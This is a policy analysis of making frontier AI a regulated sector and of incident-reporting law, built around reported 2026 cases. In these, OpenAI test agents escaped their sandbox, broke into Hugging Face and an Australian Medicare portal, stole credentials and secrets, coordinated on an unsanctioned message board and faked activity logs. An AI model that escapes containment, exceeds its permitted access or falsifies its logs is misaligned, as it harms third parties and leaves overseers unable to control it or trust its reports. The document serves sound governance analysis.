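Naming frontier AI as a sector would be the simplest way to end the argument over cloud definitions. Developers would then have duties because of what they build, whether they sold an interface, rented their computers or kept a model for internal use. Regulators could require strong protection for model weights and inspect developers' facilities before an incident. The need for this will grow if hospitals and power companies come to depend on the same few models.

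During the British debate, Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend new sectors as threats emerged, and Lord Tarassenko sought statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models (Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*). The government rejected the single regulator, but its AI minister has accepted much of the reasoning behind stronger powers. He told Parliament that the country could not rely solely on developers to assess and manage the risks (Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

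Cost is a weak objection to regulating the largest developers. If compliance cost $5 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.01 percent of its revenue at its third-quarter rate, while a rival with annual revenue of $50 million would spend 10 percent. The objection that regulation would favour incumbents is therefore stronger, particularly if hospitals and utilities came to treat sector membership as a mark of quality. Legislators could reduce this problem by covering only developers above a high threshold of computing power or use, but a small company with a dangerous model would then escape regulation.

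Duplication is a serious objection to a further designation in the EU, because it would add another supervisor without much new protection. The AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. NIS2 probably covers many of the same companies, and DORA may also apply to banks' suppliers. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the case for a new sector is stronger there. In the US, adding a sector to the official list of critical sectors would not by itself let any agency issue binding rules.

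Smith adds that regulation can slow Britain's access to the models it needs for defence, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The research found that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU. These figures deserve some weight after European banks spent months without Mythos. But they do not show what an infrastructure law would do, since a law can impose duties to secure a network without requiring permission to release a model.

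The harder problem is that a conventional infrastructure law would push a developer to keep its model available, when the safest response to an agent attacking outsiders may be to switch the model off for every customer. A law naming frontier AI as a sector would need to exempt such a shutdown from the duty of continuity. It would also need a separate duty to prevent serious harm to people who have no contract with the developer, and an inspector who can test the model itself. Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise for that work, but Ofcom, the communications regulator that would assess data centres under Kidron's amendment, would have to build or borrow it.

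## The 2026 agent break-ins and the duty to report

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. No incident-reporting law clearly required OpenAI to tell either victim. Older laws require an organisation to report the incidents it suffers. Newer rules for AI developers in California and the EU mostly apply after deaths, injuries or very large losses.

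### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full ability to find and exploit software flaws. The models, running as agents, were supposed to stay inside a sealed test environment, but they found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems between July 11 and 13. They took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, as OpenAI acknowledged in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

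Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement. It announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20, after staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21.

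OpenAI reported quickly once it knew, but it could have found out sooner. A security tool raised an alert on June 27, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after agents had overloaded an internal service, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, testing resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

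Most of what the public knows depends on what OpenAI chose to share. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents had found an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. But Mission Local reports that the researchers had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its own investigation.

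### The break-in at Medicare

On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent working on a task about medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then opened non-public files on the Medicare portal and created a small test file there. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had recorded the break-in by August 12, after a review of billions of past runs. It told the government on September 10 by emailing a public address for reporting security flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email about 36 hours later. It confirmed the flaw on September 15 and told the Australian Signals Directorate the same afternoon. The prime minister's office did not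 hear about the break-in until September 19.

The government therefore learned of the break-in 84 days after it happened. OpenAI took about 55 days to notice it, then did not tell the government for at least another 29. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident on September 24 and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

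OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

### Five reporting rules

The broadest of the American rules is not yet in force. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 and left the details to CISA. CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and the rule was still there on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The final terms are unknown, but the 2024 draft would have covered about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule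 Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

Listed companies already have to disclose serious cyber incidents to investors under Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K. The deadline runs from when the company decides that an incident is material, and it must decide without unreasonable delay. The rule covers only incidents that endanger the company's own systems or the information in them.

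A 2021 rule requires American banks to tell their federal regulator about incidents that seriously disrupt their business. It also requires banks' suppliers to warn their bank customers about long outages, so information passes from the company that knows about a problem to the companies exposed to it.

The EU's NIS2 directive requires an early warning, followed by a fuller notification and a final report within a month. A 2024 EU regulation defines which incidents are significant for cloud providers. Examples include the theft of a provider's trade secrets and a direct loss to the provider of more than €500,000.

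Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act sets the shortest deadline of the five, but only for incidents that seriously affect whether a critical asset is available.

| Rule | Who must report, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Mostly larger organisations in 16 critical sectors, to CISA | A substantial cyber incident that the organisation experiences | 72 hours after it reasonably believes the incident occurred |
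| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Listed companies, to the public | A cyber incident that the company finds material | Four business days after that finding |
| US bank rule | Banks, to their federal regulator | An incident that materially disrupts the bank, or probably will | 36 hours after the bank determines this |
| US bank rule | Banks' suppliers, to affected banks | An incident likely to disrupt services materially for four hours or more | As soon as possible |
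| NIS2 | Companies in 18 sectors, to a national authority | A significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification |
| Australian act | Whoever is responsible for a critical asset, to the Australian Signals Directorate | A cyber incident that affects the asset | 12 hours if it significantly affects availability, otherwise 72 |

### What Hugging Face and OpenAI had to report

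Four of the five rules imposed no duty on Hugging Face. CIRCIA was not in force, and Hugging Face had no listed shares, was not a bank and ran no critical asset in Australia. It may supply banks, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that the attack interrupted a bank's service for four hours.

NIS2 is the exception. Hugging Face has a large office in Paris and hosts other people's models, data and applications, so it is probably a cloud provider under EU law. Private source code plausibly counts as a trade secret. If so, and if the relevant country had put NIS2 into national law, Hugging Face had to send a warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the theft.

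None of the five rules required OpenAI to report what its agents did to Hugging Face. CIRCIA would not have changed this, because it covers only incidents that a company "experiences". OpenAI was not listed, and even a listed developer would not have to report an attack on someone else under Item 1.05 if its own systems were never in danger. The duty on banks' suppliers did not apply either, because OpenAI's products kept working.

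But OpenAI's agents also attacked OpenAI. On July 19 they broke out further into its systems and read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. OpenAI rebuilt a whole cluster of computers and hired outside investigators. This work very probably cost more than €500,000, and the EU regulation's preamble counts forensic and repair work as losses. OpenAI is probably a cloud provider under NIS2, so it may well have had to send a European authority a warning about the damage to itself. It could answer that NIS2 covers services to customers, and that the attack stayed within its research systems.

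If the CIRCIA rule had been in force, and if the administrator-level break-in that staff discovered on July 5 counted as substantial, OpenAI's report would have been due on July 8, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI might argue that its own agents could not have acted "without lawful authority" on its own computers, but that defence would be weak because nobody had authorised them to make themselves administrators. A better defence would be that losing a single internal service was not substantial.

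Such a report would probably not have protected Hugging Face, because it would have described a fault inside OpenAI, and CISA would have had three days to work out who else was in danger.

### What Medicare and OpenAI had to report

Services Australia is a government agency, so the American and EU rules did not apply to it. The Australian act generally excludes assets that the federal government owns, and the critical health-care assets it names are hospitals with intensive-care units. A note to the responsible minister on September 18 stated that the breach had no regulatory implications.

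If the act had covered the portal, Services Australia might have missed the 72-hour deadline. Its staff first saw OpenAI's email about 99 hours before they told the Australian Signals Directorate. The agency would have been on time only if the 72 hours started when it confirmed the flaw.

OpenAI's position was simpler than in the Hugging Face case. As far as the published accounts show, the agent that entered the portal did no damage to OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI had no incident of its own to report. Services Australia could not have demanded a report either. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, the agency had already acknowledged, in its plans for breaches elsewhere that expose Medicare credentials, that it had no legal power to make other organisations share information.

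The five rules therefore put the duty to report on the victim. OpenAI had a duty in July only to the extent that it was one of its agents' victims, and it had none in the Medicare case. NIS2 comes closest to an exception, because considerable damage to other people can make an incident significant under the directive. But the incident must affect the reporting company's own service. A developer whose agent causes great harm elsewhere while its own systems run normally would have a good argument that it need not report.

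### Rules that name the developer

California's SB 53 requires the developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. In a 2025 press release, the California State Senate said the bill would cover major cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, but the final text is narrower. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Most other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

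On August 10 a state official told legislators that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

That exclusion may not have applied to OpenAI's tests. It belongs to a separate category in SB 53, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls or monitoring and does not require anyone to be hurt. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. Two weeks after the hearing, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool the test's scoring system rather than the company's security staff. The deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk,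 which is hard to prove. The official may have been right, but the question deserved another look after METR's report.

SB 53 did not cover the Medicare break-in either, since nobody was hurt and the damage was slight. If it had, OpenAI's report would have been due by August 27, two weeks before the company emailed the Australian government. The report would have gone to California's emergency office, and the law would not have required anyone to pass it on.

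OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, argues that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

The EU AI Act comes closer to covering the July attack. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

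On that timetable, OpenAI had until July 25 to report the Hugging Face attack. It could object that an unreleased model did most of the damage, and that the Act does not cover research and testing before a model is released. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part, so the AI Office would have a good case for demanding a report. Its case for demanding one on the Medicare incident would be much weaker, because that agent ran on an unreleased model and did little harm.

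### Extending the duty to the source

The argument for requiring the source of a break-in to report it is that the source may be the only party that knows about it. Services Australia could not report a break-in it had not noticed. If a law had given OpenAI 72 hours from August 12 to report, the government would have heard by August 15, 26 days earlier than it did. The law would not have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI noticed unless it also required developers to monitor their agents more closely.

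One developer can also have many victims. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Under the older rules, regulators would learn of those incidents through scattered reports from different victims, if at all, and no regulator could easily see that the same company was behind them. US environmental law deals with a similar problem by making whoever runs a site report a large chemical spill immediately, because people downstream may not know what is in the water.

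OpenAI's Kwon told the Sydney hearing that the company had been trying to devise a standard for "our voluntary actions" and would support mandatory disclosure, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI had by then reported a later break-in to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, so a 72-hour deadline looks workable. A report made that early could contain only basic facts, and METR wants independent investigators to look for causes afterwards, with access to the models, full transcripts and staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

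#### Duplicate reports

Companies already complain about reporting one incident to several agencies. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that defence contractors must separately report to the military within 72 hours, and listed companies must also file with the SEC. CIRCIA makes an exception for incidents a company has reported to another agency that shares information with CISA. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing ones, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

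A report from the source of an attack would add information that the victim's report lacks. In July, Hugging Face found the name of an internal OpenAI system in its records, and OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials in its own records. The companies realised they were investigating the same attack only when they compared their findings.

#### Legal exposure

A developer that reports its agent's break-in gives prosecutors and victims a written account of what it did wrong. KQED quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, as saying that the same attack by a foreign state would probably be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That law generally punishes intentional access, so a prosecutor would struggle to use it against a developer that did not know what its agent was doing. Even so, the developer's lawyers would have reason to advise delaying the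 report.

CIRCIA reduces this fear for victims by barring the report itself as evidence in court. Congress could give developers the same protection, but that would be harder to justify because the people their agents harmed may need to sue. A fair compromise would protect the report but leave the developer's logs and internal messages available to courts, as CIRCIA already does for victims.

#### Noise

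An agent can make thousands of failed attempts to enter other systems, and a law that required a report of each one would overwhelm officials. Industry groups have already objected that CIRCIA would require too many reports of low-impact incidents, according to the law-firm alert *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). Even deciding what to report can be expensive. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for possible incidents.

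A narrower trigger would solve most of this problem. The law could require a developer to report only when its agent enters another organisation's non-public systems or data without permission. That would cover the agent's entry into the Medicare portal but not its failed attempt at the Australian health institute. OpenAI notified 100 organisations between July 20 and October 6, or slightly more than one a day, which is manageable for an agency preparing to take reports from hundreds of thousands of companies.

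The trigger for reporting should not depend on how much damage the victim suffered. Services Australia rated the Medicare incident "low" in impact, which was reasonable for Medicare. But it was much more serious as evidence about OpenAI, whose agent had entered a government system without permission and whose staff took nearly eight weeks to find out.

#### Who could change the rules

CISA cannot use its final rule to extend CIRCIA to the organisation where an incident originated, because Congress limited the statute to incidents that an organisation experiences. The SEC could add an AI item to Form 8-K, but that would cover only listed developers. Australia may act sooner, as its government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

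A new law should also specify who gets the warning, since OpenAI's email to Services Australia sat unnoticed in a public inbox for a day and a half. One model is the US bank rule, which requires suppliers to notify a contact the bank has chosen. But the victim of a runaway agent usually has no contract with the developer, so a national cyber agency would have to take the report at any hour and find the right person to tell.
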